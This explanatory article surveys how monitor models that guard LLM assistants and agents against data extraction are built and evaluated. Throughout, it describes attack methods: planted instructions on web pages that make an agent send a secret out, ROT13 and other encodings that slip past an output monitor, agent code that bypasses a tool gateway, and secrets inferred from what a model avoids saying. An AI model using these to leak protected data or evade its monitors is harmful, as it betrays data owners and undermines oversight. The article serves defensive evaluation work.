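# Testing whether a monitor model blocks data extraction, including by attacks it was not trained on

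## Protected data, extraction attacks and the monitor

A monitor model is an AI model that checks the traffic of another AI system, called the guarded model, and can block part of it. The literature has no settled name for the monitor, which is also called a guard model, guardrail or detector. Companies run monitors alongside chatbots and assistants built on large language models, partly to keep confidential information from getting out. Protected data is information that the guarded model may use but must not disclose to the person or program querying it. An extraction attack is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to make the guarded model disclose that data.

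A separate monitor is needed because a language model may follow a user's instructions even when the developer has told it that a record is confidential. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents reach the model as one sequence, and that nothing in the model strictly separates the developer's commands from the rest. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a list of security risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, therefore prefers an independent check on the model's output to instructions that tell the model to keep quiet.

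### What there is to protect

The most familiar kind of protected data is the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation to set the assistant's role and rules. Developers put work into these prompts, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that they can amount to commercial secrets. They can also be easy to extract. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

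OWASP argues that nobody should treat a system prompt as secret. Passwords and access rules belong in systems that the model does not directly reach, and a patient user can work out many of a prompt's rules by watching how the assistant behaves. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) treats the protected parts of a prompt as an asset worth defending. Both can be right, because OWASP's advice is about what to write into a prompt, and a monitor is for prompts whose developers did not or could not follow that advice. According to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, OWASP's 2026 list widens the category from system prompts to all text that an application feeds to the model without showing it to the user, including retrieved passages and tool descriptions.

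Retrieved passages come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant text in a document store and adds it to the model's context, which is everything the model processes to produce a reply. Users are supposed to benefit from these documents without receiving them whole, and it can be hard to draw the line. For example, a company may intend the model to summarize a private report, but reproducing the report page by page would be a leak. NIST observes that users can sometimes get database rows or long stretches of document text just by asking.

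A developer or a tester can also put a single secret in the context. This is the clearest case to study, because the secret either comes out or it doesn't. Pfister and colleagues collected 279,000 attacks through Gandalf, a public game they built in which players try to get a password out of a language model.

Other records stay outside the context until the system fetches them. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it call tools, such as a database search. The user cannot query the database directly. Instead, the agent picks a tool, writes the search terms and composes an answer from the results. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this indirect access offers limited protection. The attack sent task-like requests through the public interface and collected only the final answers. It recovered 66.3% of the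 records behind the target tool on average, even when the attacker had no description of the agent's other tools.

Text memorised in training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, distinguish it from everything the model receives at run time, and their results show that a test can easily confuse the two. They searched models' replies for real email addresses and phone numbers from the training data. Between 29% and 53% of the raw matches in their main experiment were already in the input, so the model could have copied them from there. A company defending its data can list what it put in the context, but it usually can't list what the weights contain. Without such a list, a monitor has nothing definite to compare a reply with.

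Copying a model's abilities by querying it many times is a different problem from data extraction, because the copier wants to reproduce the model, not obtain the confidential information it holds or can access.

### Direct and planted attacks

In a direct attack, the attacker is the user and needs only what NIST calls query access, the ability to send messages and read the replies.

In a planted attack, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, a third party writes instructions into a web page, email or document that the guarded system will later read. In NIST's example, a planted instruction makes an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker. The user is often the victim. Their request can be innocent and the data leaves in an outgoing email, so the conversation on their screen may show no trace of the leak. Whether a monitor has any chance of catching such an attack therefore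 depends on where it is placed in the system.

### Where a monitor can sit

Deployed toolkits let developers place a monitor at several points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists checks on user inputs, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and their results, and the model's output. Checks on input and output are the most common. Researchers have added monitors that read the guarded model's internal signals.

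A monitor on user input acts earliest, because it can stop a message before the guarded model processes it and leaks anything. AdvGuard, the monitor that Nayan and colleagues built, works this way. It reads messages in order, labelled by session (a session is everything one user sends in one sitting), so it can detect an attack spread over many messages that look harmless individually. It has no access to the replies or to the prompt it protects, so it can detect behaviour associated with extraction but not whether a leak has happened. Nayan and colleagues exclude attacks that arrive only through documents or tools, since these never reach the monitor. The task-like requests that Zang and colleagues used do reach an input monitor, but their wording may give little sign of extraction.

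A monitor on the output can compare the reply with the protected data if the operator supplies that data. NIST describes defences that look for a particular word or phrase, or for runs of words that the reply shares with the prompt, but adds that their rigour remains unproven. A literal comparison misses a reply that translates or encodes the data, and a monitor that checks each reply alone can miss a record released in pieces across several replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that obfuscation and indirect phrasing often defeat text filters on both inputs and outputs, and recommends that filters take the conversation's history into account. Doing so would help catch a record released in pieces, but not data that leaves through a tool call and never appears in a reply.

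For agents, a monitor can instead check each proposed action before it runs: which tool the agent is about to call, what content it will send, and where the content will go. This covers the forwarded email but not a leak in the text of an answer. The central observation of *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) is that a monitor can check only the actions that cross the point where it sits. A gateway between an agent and its tool servers receives each request in full, but code that the agent runs can bypass the gateway by opening a network connection directly. Monitoring from the operating system's kernel catches nearly every action, but its records lack the content that a confidentiality check needs.

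The remaining place for a monitor is inside the guarded model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. *GateWatch* (2026) explains that a probe can need far less computation than a second language model acting as judge, because the guarded model computes its activations anyway. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that is easier to obtain. Its monitor, LeakGauge, ends the input with a fixed sentence announcing a disclosure and records the probability the guarded model assigns to each word of that sentence. These probabilities form different patterns for attacks and ordinary requests, and a small network turns them into a risk score.

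*AI Security Leaderboard* describes monitors on activations as harder to bypass than text filters in many cases, because they draw on the same computation that produces the reply. But a company that uses a rented model over the internet may have no access to these signals. The signals can also show a tendency to leak when no leak occurs. Zhang and colleagues expect an attack to shift the probabilities even when the model's safety training prevents disclosure. And an ordinary-looking request may produce no unusual signal even though its answer gives an attacker one more piece of a record.

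### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Marlow Supplies, an imaginary company that sells pumps, has an assistant that answers questions from its sales staff. The assistant's context holds one confidential record, the price Marlow has agreed with its largest customer. The assistant needs this price to check that no other quote undercuts it, but it must not reveal the price to the staff. A monitor gives each incoming message a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks the message if the score reaches a fixed threshold.

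Suppose Marlow tries the monitor on five attacks and five legitimate requests. The table lists them from highest score to lowest, with the monitor's decision at each of two thresholds.

| Message | Kind | Risk score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request for the record | Attack | 0.95 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Request with a false claim of authority | Attack | 0.88 | Blocked | Blocked |
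| Request disguised as a formatting task | Attack | 0.74 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Question about which discounts staff may offer | Legitimate | 0.66 | Blocked | Passed |
| Last in a series of narrowing questions | Attack | 0.61 | Blocked | Passed |
| Request to repeat the last answer as a list | Legitimate | 0.41 | Passed | Passed |
| Ordinary price query, chosen to reveal the record by inference | Attack | 0.32 | Passed | Passed |
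| Request for a quote on forty pumps | Legitimate | 0.20 | Passed | Passed |
| Question about a delivery date | Legitimate | 0.12 | Passed | Passed |
| Question about opening hours | Legitimate | 0.05 | Passed | Passed |

The block rate is the share of attacks that the monitor blocks. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor blocks four of the five attacks, so the block rate is 80%. Many papers, including one by Nayan and colleagues, call this recall. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the monitor blocks, here one in five, or 20%. If Marlow raises the threshold to 0.7, the false-positive rate falls to zero and the block rate to 60%. If Marlow lowers it to 0.3, the monitor blocks all five attacks and two of the five legitimate requests. A block rate is therefore not very informative without the false-positive rate, since, as Pfister and colleagues note, blocking every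 input gives perfect security but makes the assistant useless.

The block rate also counts every attack equally, whether or not it would have worked. The guarded model might have refused the open request for the record on its own, but blocking that request still raises the monitor's block rate. Two other measures, leak recall and residual leak rate, take into account what leaks.

Researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the block rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate request, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

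With five attacks and five legitimate requests, there are 25 pairs to compare. The three highest-scoring attacks each outscore all five legitimate requests, which makes 15 pairs. The attack at 0.61 outscores four and the attack at 0.32 outscores three. The attack therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.88. However, Marlow's staff will use the monitor at a single threshold, and two monitors with the same AUROC can behave quite differently at the threshold a company picks.

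### Training, validation and test sets

The builders of a monitor normally divide their examples, each labelled as an attack or a legitimate request, into three sets. The monitor learns from the training set. The builders use the validation set to make choices about the monitor, such as where to put the threshold. They leave the test set alone until those choices are final, then use it to measure the monitor's performance. For one component of AdvGuard, Nayan and colleagues split their examples 70:20:10.

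Marlow's ten messages show what goes wrong without this separation. Suppose the company tries several thresholds on them, picks 0.7 because it blocks no legitimate request, and reports a false-positive rate of 0%. The rate is 0% partly because the company chose a threshold that made it so. Any threshold above 0.66 would have given 0% on these five legitimate requests, and a sixth could easily score 0.8 and be blocked. To learn the real rate, Marlow needs many more than five legitimate requests, none of them used to choose the threshold.

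Separate training, tuning and test sets keep builders from grading a monitor on examples used to develop it, but they don't ensure that the test set contains new kinds of attack. If all three sets come from one collection, a disguised formatting task in the test set probably has close relatives in the training set, and the monitor may only need to recognise a familiar type of attack. Builders can also test on held-out attacks, which they exclude from both training and tuning. But someone already knew of those attacks, and a live attacker can change tactics after each refusal.

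Suppose Marlow does all this properly and its monitor blocks every attack in the test set. What can Marlow conclude about attacks it did not have?

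## How a leak is counted and how a block is scored

The block rate includes attacks that would have failed even without the monitor. Before Marlow can conclude anything about new attacks, it also has to run the attacks without the monitor and decide whether each reply revealed the price.

### Comparing a reply with the protected data

If the protected data is a planted secret, such as the password in Gandalf, a program can search each reply for it, and a match is close to proof of a leak. Leaks of a system prompt or a report are harder to detect, because a reply can disclose most of the text without repeating it word for word. Exact match counts a leak only if the recovered text is identical to the protected text, and substring match counts one only if the recovered text contains the entire protected text.

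Exact match and substring match are both very strict measures of a leak. Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against an automated extraction attack called PLeak and computed several scores on the same outputs. Across seven datasets, exact match and substring match never rose above 0.02, while two looser measures of resemblance ranged from 0.08 to 0.33. These scores don't establish whether anything leaked, since the strict measures can miss a leak and the looser ones pick up words that even unrelated English texts share.

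One of those looser measures, ROUGE-L, rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, not necessarily next to each other. For a reply S and a protected text T, recall is the share of the protected text that this list covers:

recall = LCS(S, T) / |T|

Here LCS(S, T) is the number of words in the list and |T| is the number of words in T. Dividing LCS(S, T) by |S| instead of |T| gives precision, the share of the reply that comes from the protected text. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) gives the full ROUGE-L score, which combines precision and recall. A common rule is to count a leak when recall exceeds 0.5.

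*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing leaks from retrieval systems, uses recall alone because precision falls with every extra word the model adds. If a 400-word reply contains the whole of a 100-word passage, recall is 1.0 and precision is 0.25, and their harmonic mean, the usual way to combine them, is 0.4. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) uses the lower of recall and precision, which would give this reply 0.25. Taking the lower value suits a task where the output should be a particular text and nothing else, but it would badly understate a leak.

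Suppose Marlow's record reads "The agreed price for Halden is 412 pounds per pump", which is ten words long. The table shows how three checks treat six possible replies.

| Reply | Discloses the price? | Contains "412"? | Contains the whole record? | LCS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agreed price for Halden is 412 pounds per pump. | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| I can tell you that the price is 412 pounds. | Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 |
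| The agreed price for Halden is confidential. | No | No | No | 0.6 |
| Halden pays four hundred and twelve a unit. | Yes | No | No | 0.1 |
| Halden paie 412 livres par pompe. | Yes | Yes | No | 0.2 |
| Halden pays between 400 and 420 pounds. | Partly | No | No | 0.2 |

Recall does badly here because the refusal scores higher than every disclosure except the verbatim copy. The second reply has a recall of exactly 0.5, so it is not a leak in LeakDojo, which requires recall above 0.5. It would be a leak in the same team's later analysis for LeakGauge, which requires at least 0.5. Searching for the number works better and catches the French translation, but it misses the price in words and the narrow range. None of the three checks would detect a leak in an encoded reply unless the evaluator decoded it first.

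A ten-word record exaggerates the problem, but longer texts have it too. In the LeakGauge study, Zhang and colleagues found that one model's average recall was 0.53 in replies to attacks and 0.18 in replies to ordinary requests.

The choice of cut-off often makes little difference. *LeakDojo* tested cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and most results barely changed. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that complies with an attack tends to copy whole passages, while a model that refuses copies almost nothing. In one of the exceptions, an attack on OpenAI's o4-mini with a store of emails from the energy company Enron, the amount counted as leaked fell from 24.8% of the possible maximum at a cut-off of 0.3 to 12.0% at 0.9. Cut-offs do vary this widely between papers, and *PSM* (2025), a study of system-prompt extraction, uses 0.9.

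Semantic similarity is meant to catch paraphrase. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between the two lists. Related measures, such as BERTScore, compare embeddings word by word. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such scores can mislead. The target instruction told an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise coming events. A version that told the agent to refuse each of these steps scored 84.0 out of 100 on ROUGE-L and 96.7 on BERTScore. A version with the right content, rearranged into labelled fields, scored 27.3 and 86.5.

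Li and colleagues prefer to compare whole sentences and count how many of the prompt's key terms the attacker recovered. They also run the service on the extracted prompt and check whether it behaves as it did with the original. This last test is probably closest to what the owner of a system prompt cares about, since a competitor wants the behaviour more than the wording, but it is useless for detecting a leaked price or password.

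### Judge models

An evaluator can also show the reply and the protected data to another language model and ask whether the reply reveals any of the data. This judge can recognise data that has been translated or paraphrased. *PSM* counts a leak if either recall or a judge indicates one.

Judges have most trouble with partial disclosure, and they don't all err in the same direction. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a judge agreed with human review on 93 of 100 conversations. In the other seven, the assistant had revealed part of a secret or hinted strongly at it. The judge sometimes flagged these as leaks, although the rule required full disclosure. The judge in *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of workplace agents, matched the human majority 88% of the time and missed about 10% of cases, mostly subtle ones. *CI-Work* therefore treats its leak rates as a lower bound.

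The human labels are not always reliable either. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), eight people rated how much detail about a person each output disclosed. On ten shared outputs, pairs of raters gave fully identical ratings only 39.5% of the time. On the benchmark's individual scales, pairs of people agreed on 57% to 66% of ratings. Two judge models agreed on 71% to 88% across a larger set of outputs, but they may have agreed because they made the same mistakes.

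A judge model agrees with people more often when the evaluator defines in advance exactly what is protected. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gives its judge an explicit list of protected attributes and has it refer to the leaked content. The judge agreed with people on 92.0% of 50 tasks (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 96.8%) and on 95.5% of 157 separate attributes. Cohen's kappa for the tasks was 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By contrast, *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) compared the judge supplied with PrivacyLens, an established benchmark, against two readers and found a kappa of only about 0.51. The two readers disagreed on five items, all from defences that reword sensitive text instead of masking it. Examples can also help. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), four judge models disagreed substantially until the researchers showed them human labels for the same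 prompt.

A judge that reads one reply at a time can miss a secret released in pieces, as can a monitor that checks each reply alone. For example, one reply might show that Halden pays more than 400 pounds and another that it pays less than 420. To count this leak, the evaluator has to score the session's replies together.

### Three leak rates

Once the evaluator has a rule for leaks, the rates are simple. Let N be the number of attack attempts, L the number that would leak if no monitor acted, and K the number of those L that the monitor blocks. Then:

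undefended leak rate = L / N

leak recall = K / L

residual leak rate = (L − K) / N

It follows that the residual leak rate equals the undefended leak rate multiplied by (1 − leak recall).

Suppose Marlow collects 1,000 attempts, of which 300 would leak. Its monitor blocks 900 of the 1,000, including 240 of those 300.

| | Would leak | Would not leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 240 | 660 | 900 |
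| Passed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The monitor blocks 900 of the 1,000 attempts, a block rate of 90%, but only 240 of the 300 that would leak, a leak recall of 80%. The leak rate falls from 30% to 6%, and 60 of the 100 attempts that pass the monitor leak. The monitor blocks a larger share, 94%, of the attempts that would have failed anyway. This could easily happen in practice, because a crude request is easy for the monitor to recognise and also easy for the guarded model to refuse. Another monitor might block only 500 attempts, including all 300 that would leak, which would give it a block rate of 50% and a residual leak rate of zero.

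Many published scores don't show which of these two monitors a company is buying. In the main LeakGauge tests, Zhang and colleagues label each message as an attack or an ordinary query, regardless of how the guarded model would have replied. Their scores therefore measure how well LeakGauge detects attacks and can't be used to calculate leak recall.

The weakness of the residual leak rate is that it depends heavily on the guarded model and the attacks. With the same leak recall of 80%, a model that leaks on 60% of attempts would still leak on 12%, and one that leaks on 1% would leak on 0.2%. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an attack meant to reconstruct clinical notes from their embeddings. With no defence, the reconstructions scored 0.009 on ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect copy. A low score with a defence in place would not have shown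 that the defence worked, because the attack already failed without one.

To measure L, the evaluator can let every attempt through and only record what the monitor would have done. L still varies somewhat, because language models choose their words partly at random. When LeakDojo varied the setting that controls this randomness, the amount that one attack leaked ranged from 39.4% to 56.5% of the maximum. This range is large enough that an evaluator comparing two monitors should run each attempt several times, or score both monitors on the same set of replies, although Zhang and colleagues consider the effect small.

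All three rates count attempts, so they don't measure how much data got out. In LeakDojo's tests on Gemini 3 Flash with a store of scientific documents, one attack leaked something on every attempt but obtained only 6.7% of the passages available to it, because it kept retrieving the same ones. Another leaked something on 99.5% of attempts and obtained 52.5% of the passages. A company protecting a large document store would want to know both the share of attempts that leak and the share of passages obtained.

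### Copied text and recovered facts

Liu and colleagues searched the literature up to 17 July 2026 and found 118 papers that tested a defence for retrieval systems. Two trained annotators sorted each paper by its primary endpoint, the event that its main score records. Only 21 papers (17.8%) mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. The largest group, 47 papers, measured whether a system resisted tampering, such as planted false documents, or credited its sources correctly. Another 26 measured whether it kept restricted documents out of the search or declined to answer. Papers in several groups report an "attack success rate", but in a tampering study that rate can be zero even if the system quotes its private documents to anyone who asks.

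The survey also includes an experiment that measures leakage in three ways. It uses 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with three questions about each document that are hidden from the attacker. The defence is an output guard that standardises formatting, then removes any stretch of text matching eight consecutive words of a protected document. An automated attacker makes three queries, choosing each after seeing the previous response. The evaluators then check whether the responses copy at least 20 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), whether they contain answers to the hidden questions, and whether a search program can identify the source document from them.

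The table gives the results for two of the models, each tested on 40 documents, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Guard | Copying, visible | Copying, after decoding | Source identified | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 55.0% | 72.5% | 25.0% (12.5–40.0) | 60.0% (45.8–73.3) |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.5% (27.5–57.5) | 48.3% (36.7–60.8) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 50.0% | 67.5% | 25.0% (12.5–37.5) | 40.8% (27.5–54.2) |
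| Qwen2.5-3B | On | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% (5.0–27.5) | 31.7% (20.8–41.7) |

The zeros were certain in advance because a copied run of 20 tokens contains the shorter runs that the guard removes, so the guard and the score apply nearly the same rule. The columns for hidden facts and sources are a better test, and there the guard made little detectable difference across 40 documents. Source identification rose on Qwen3-8B, but the intervals overlap too much to draw a conclusion from that. In the two copying columns, about a quarter of the copying without the guard appeared only after decoding, so an evaluator who read replies only as displayed would have missed it.

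In a separate test, the attacker asked for detailed paraphrases. Phi-4-14B, a third model, copied almost nothing even without the guard (4.7%), so the guard had little to remove. The guard only reduced the share of hidden facts in the replies from 46.0% to 38.4%, and the search program identified the source document 90.6% of the time with or without the guard.

The finding that facts can get past a guard against copying looks reliable, but it is less clear how far to trust the figure of 48.3%. The program that checks for hidden facts looks for the exact answer, and it detected only 51.8% of the cases in which human raters saw some recovery of the source, which suggests the true figure is higher. But Qwen3-8B may have known some of the Wikipedia facts from its training, which would inflate the figure. Recovery with the guard on was 62.7% for Wikipedia documents and 24.4% for scientific papers.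 Human raters also judged replies to other prompts with the guard on, 18 from each model. They found substantial recovery in 38.9% of the replies from Phi-4-14B and in none from Qwen3-8B.

The number of queries also mattered, and a test that allowed only one per document would have made the guard look very effective. On Qwen3-8B with the guard on, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one query, 5.0% after two, and 48.3% after three.

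### Leaks in replies to harmless requests

In all of these tests the attacker asks for something that the documents contain. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) that a model can also leak information about a secret while answering an unrelated request. They gave eight proprietary models a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then sent ordinary requests, many of them for lists or tables of numbers, and trained a small language model to work out the secret from the replies. They could make the training examples themselves by giving the same public models secrets they had chosen.

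With two-digit secrets, this decoder recovered the whole number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it succeeded 82% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% for a random guess. Reaching 82% required choosing each request based on the digits already inferred; fixed requests succeeded 44% of the time on the same model. With eight digits, the decoder got 41% of individual digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance.

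These are best-case results for the attacker, because for each model and secret length the researchers report the requests and the number of queries that leaked most. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing measurable for secrets of four or more digits. Requests for open-ended writing leaked almost nothing on any model. The attacker also has to know which model is in use and how long the secret is.

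Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression. A model told to protect a number tends to avoid it everywhere, including in lists of random numbers, where it should sometimes appear. They define suppression as 1 − P/U, where P is how often the secret appears among the numbers of its length that the model produces, and U is how often it would appear if the model chose all numbers of that length equally often. A model that never produces the secret scores 1. When the context also contained several other numbers, the decoder could recover only the protected one. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, although this mostly reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models. On Claude Opus 4.6, replacing a one-line instruction with a long, emphatic confidentiality policy raised the decoder's accuracy per digit from 5% to 64%.

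A monitor that looks for attack wording can't detect this attack, because asking for random numbers is an ordinary request. Blocking it would mean blocking everyone who wants random numbers. Comparing the reply with the secret doesn't help either, because the attacker can infer the secret from its absence. A filter that removed the number whenever it came up by chance would create the same gap in the replies.

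Judge models have the same difficulty because they look for a secret that the text states or implies. A second experiment tested whether Claude Opus 4.6's routine replies could be used to tell if its context included particular facts about a user, such as a health condition. It compared a trained decoder with a judge that only read the text. At the judge's false-positive rate of 2.4%, the judge detected 8.2% of the facts that were present and the decoder detected 14.0%. The decoder still missed most of the facts, and the test covered only one user profile, but some of the facts it detected never appeared in the text.

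None of this would show up in the three leak rates, because L is zero by any of the usual checks. Fairoze and colleagues instead measure how much uncertainty about the secret remains after the decoder has read the replies. A random two-digit number starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and the best configuration on Gemini 3.1 Pro left 0.54 bits. Marlow's price, a three-digit number that its assistant is told to protect, is the kind of value at risk. However, the experiments used random numbers, and a real price is easier to guess from the start.

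## Keeping attacks out of the training data

Besides counting leaks, an evaluator has to choose which attacks to test. If the monitor's builders had already seen those attacks, a low leak rate may only reflect their preparation. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, demonstrate this problem using a simple monitor that involves no training.

An agent running GPT-4o received a made-up secret and a request to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to encode the secret and send it to an outside address. The agent's tools only recorded what it tried to send, so nothing real could leak. The monitor read each outgoing call and blocked any that would send the secret anywhere except one trusted address.

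The first version of the monitor searched for the secret exactly as written, and most encodings got past it. The secret leaked in 56.7% of attempts with no monitor and 50.0% with this one. The second version normalised the text before searching, by removing separators and reversing the encodings that Rahman and Kim had anticipated. None of 120 attempts then leaked. Next they tried three encodings that they had left out of the normaliser. Of 60 attempts, 20 leaked (33.3%), and all 20 used ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

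The average leak rate of 33.3% makes the monitor look better than it was. The other two encodings leaked nothing even without a monitor, because GPT-4o could not write one of them correctly and did not follow the instruction to use the other. The undefended leak rate on the held-out encodings was therefore also 33.3%, and the monitor's leak recall was zero. Because only one held-out encoding worked, the test shows that the monitor can fail on an unanticipated encoding but gives little indication of how often it would.

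Rahman and Kim also showed pages with the held-out encodings to a judge model, which they had told to look for instructions to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 30, because the pages still openly asked for the secret. Whether an attack is held out therefore depends on what the monitor reads. These attacks were new to the monitor on outgoing calls, but the pages contained the kind of instruction the judge had been told to find.

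Anyone can read a normaliser's code to see which encodings it covers. A trained monitor has no such list, so its builders have to leave some attacks out of the training data and test whether the monitor blocks them.

### Seven ways to choose the test attacks

The table runs from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Test attacks | New to the monitor | Not new |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | The particular pairing of attack and data | Templates, protected data, families, sources |
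| Unseen protected content | The data under attack | Every template |
| Unseen templates | The wording | The data, and usually the families and sources |
| Both unseen | The wording and the data | Usually the families and sources |
| Unseen family | The method or program that produced the attacks | Whatever the families have in common |
| Unseen source dataset | One group's habits in collecting, formatting and labelling | Attacks that several datasets copied from the same place |
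| Attacks written after training | The text itself | Older techniques that the writer reuses |

Suppose Marlow writes 20 attack templates and aims each at 50 invented price records, which gives 1,000 attacks. If it picks 200 at random for the test, each template will have about 40 attacks in the training set and 10 in the test set, so the monitor can catch the test attacks just by recognising the 20 wordings it was trained on. If Marlow keeps back four whole templates instead, the test set still has 200 attacks, but none of their wordings were in training. But Marlow then has only four new wordings to judge the monitor by.

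A check for near-duplicates can miss shared templates. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) deliberately uses the same templates in its training and test sets. It still reports no near-duplicates between the training and test attacks, and 79.9% of the four-word runs in the test attacks never occurred in training. The check presumably missed the templates because most of the text it compared came from the documents around the attacks. The detector's 99.4% recall therefore measures how well it detects familiar templates in new documents.

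Templates also matter because much of an attack's effect comes from them. In Rahman and Kim's experiments, several pretexts for including the secret caused no leaks on freshly written pages. Four pretexts of the same kind caused leaks in 10 of 40 attempts when the researchers put them into wording that already worked.

A large family of attacks can contain little variety. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. The prompts in one published family made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end. The researchers had to build their own version with 850 different requests to test whether detection carried over from one request to another.

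Testing on a source dataset left out of training helps detect a monitor that has learned one research group's habits. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which ordinary splits inflated AUROC by several points compared with this test. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, holds out one source of attacks and one source of legitimate requests at the same time. This is sensible because a monitor could otherwise do well by recognising the style of its legitimate training requests and blocking everything else. A new dataset may still not contain new attacks. Narendra warns that many collections take prompts from the same few upstream sources, although all the exact duplicates that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found across datasets were legitimate prompts.

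Only attacks written after training are certain to have text that was not in the training data. How much they differ from older attacks depends on the writer. They also have to work when no monitor is in place. Rahman and Kim wrote thirteen new framings for their attack, and none caused a leak in 130 unmonitored attempts.

The table ranks tests by how much the evaluator withholds, which is not always how hard they turn out to be.

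### LeakGauge on unseen templates and unseen data

LeakGauge, the monitor that adds a sentence announcing a disclosure to the input and reads its word probabilities, has the clearest published comparison of the first four tests. The sentence is the same for every message and contains none of the protected text. The guarded model processes it together with the input, before writing anything. If x is the input and z₁, z₂, …, z_T are the tokens of the sentence, LeakGauge records the logarithm of each token's probability, given everything before it:

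ℓ_t = log P(z_t | x, z₁, …, z_{t−1}), for t = 1, …, T

The network that turns these numbers into a risk score has one hidden layer of 16 units and fewer than 500 parameters. It is the only part that learns from examples of attacks, since the guarded model stays unchanged. If the message passes the check, the guarded model can reuse the computation it has already done on the input and start answering. The check added 10.34 milliseconds per message in Zhang and colleagues' tests on an 8-billion-parameter model.

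A sentence announcing disclosure should be a more natural continuation of an attack than of an ordinary question. Zhang and colleagues compared this fixed sentence with two alternatives. One uses the first 20 tokens of the protected text instead. The other adds no text and uses the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input, so it depends heavily on how the message is worded.

For system prompts, the researchers used 212 prompts from a public repository and 83 attack templates from two collections, Raccoon and LeakDojo. They reserved 30% of the prompts and 30% of the templates for testing. The table gives the average AUROC over eleven models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

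| Test | Disclosure sentence | Start of protected text | Last tokens of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.983 (0.954–0.999) | 0.934 (0.869–0.986) | 0.974 (0.954–0.998) |
| Unseen prompts | 0.977 (0.947–0.998) | 0.916 (0.815–0.982) | 0.971 (0.939–0.997) |
| Unseen templates | 0.973 (0.946–0.994) | 0.902 (0.835–0.959) | 0.764 (0.557–0.903) |
| Both unseen | 0.966 (0.944–0.991) | 0.894 (0.813–0.962) | 0.753 (0.545–0.887) |

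The version that uses the last tokens of the input scores very well in the first two rows but poorly in the third. On Llama-4-Scout, its AUROC was 0.983 on the random sample and 0.557 on unseen templates, which is little better than guessing. With the disclosure sentence, the same model scored 0.976 and 0.974. A company that ran only the random test would have picked the wrong version on four of the eleven models, including this one. Testing on new protected data would hardly have helped, because the weakness was in the wording the monitor had learned.

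Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on retrieved documents. They trained the monitor on encyclopedia and finance texts, then tested it on other collections containing emails, biomedical documents and scientific claims. With both content and templates unseen, the disclosure sentence gave an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.999. For six of the eleven models, this was higher than the AUROC on the random sample, so a test that withholds more from training can be easier.

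Two control experiments help rule out trivial explanations. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained the network, AUROC fell to about 0.5, so the network was not just memorising individual examples. When they replaced the disclosure sentence with one about planning a weekend trip, AUROC with both prompts and templates unseen fell by 0.178 on average, so the sentence's meaning evidently matters.

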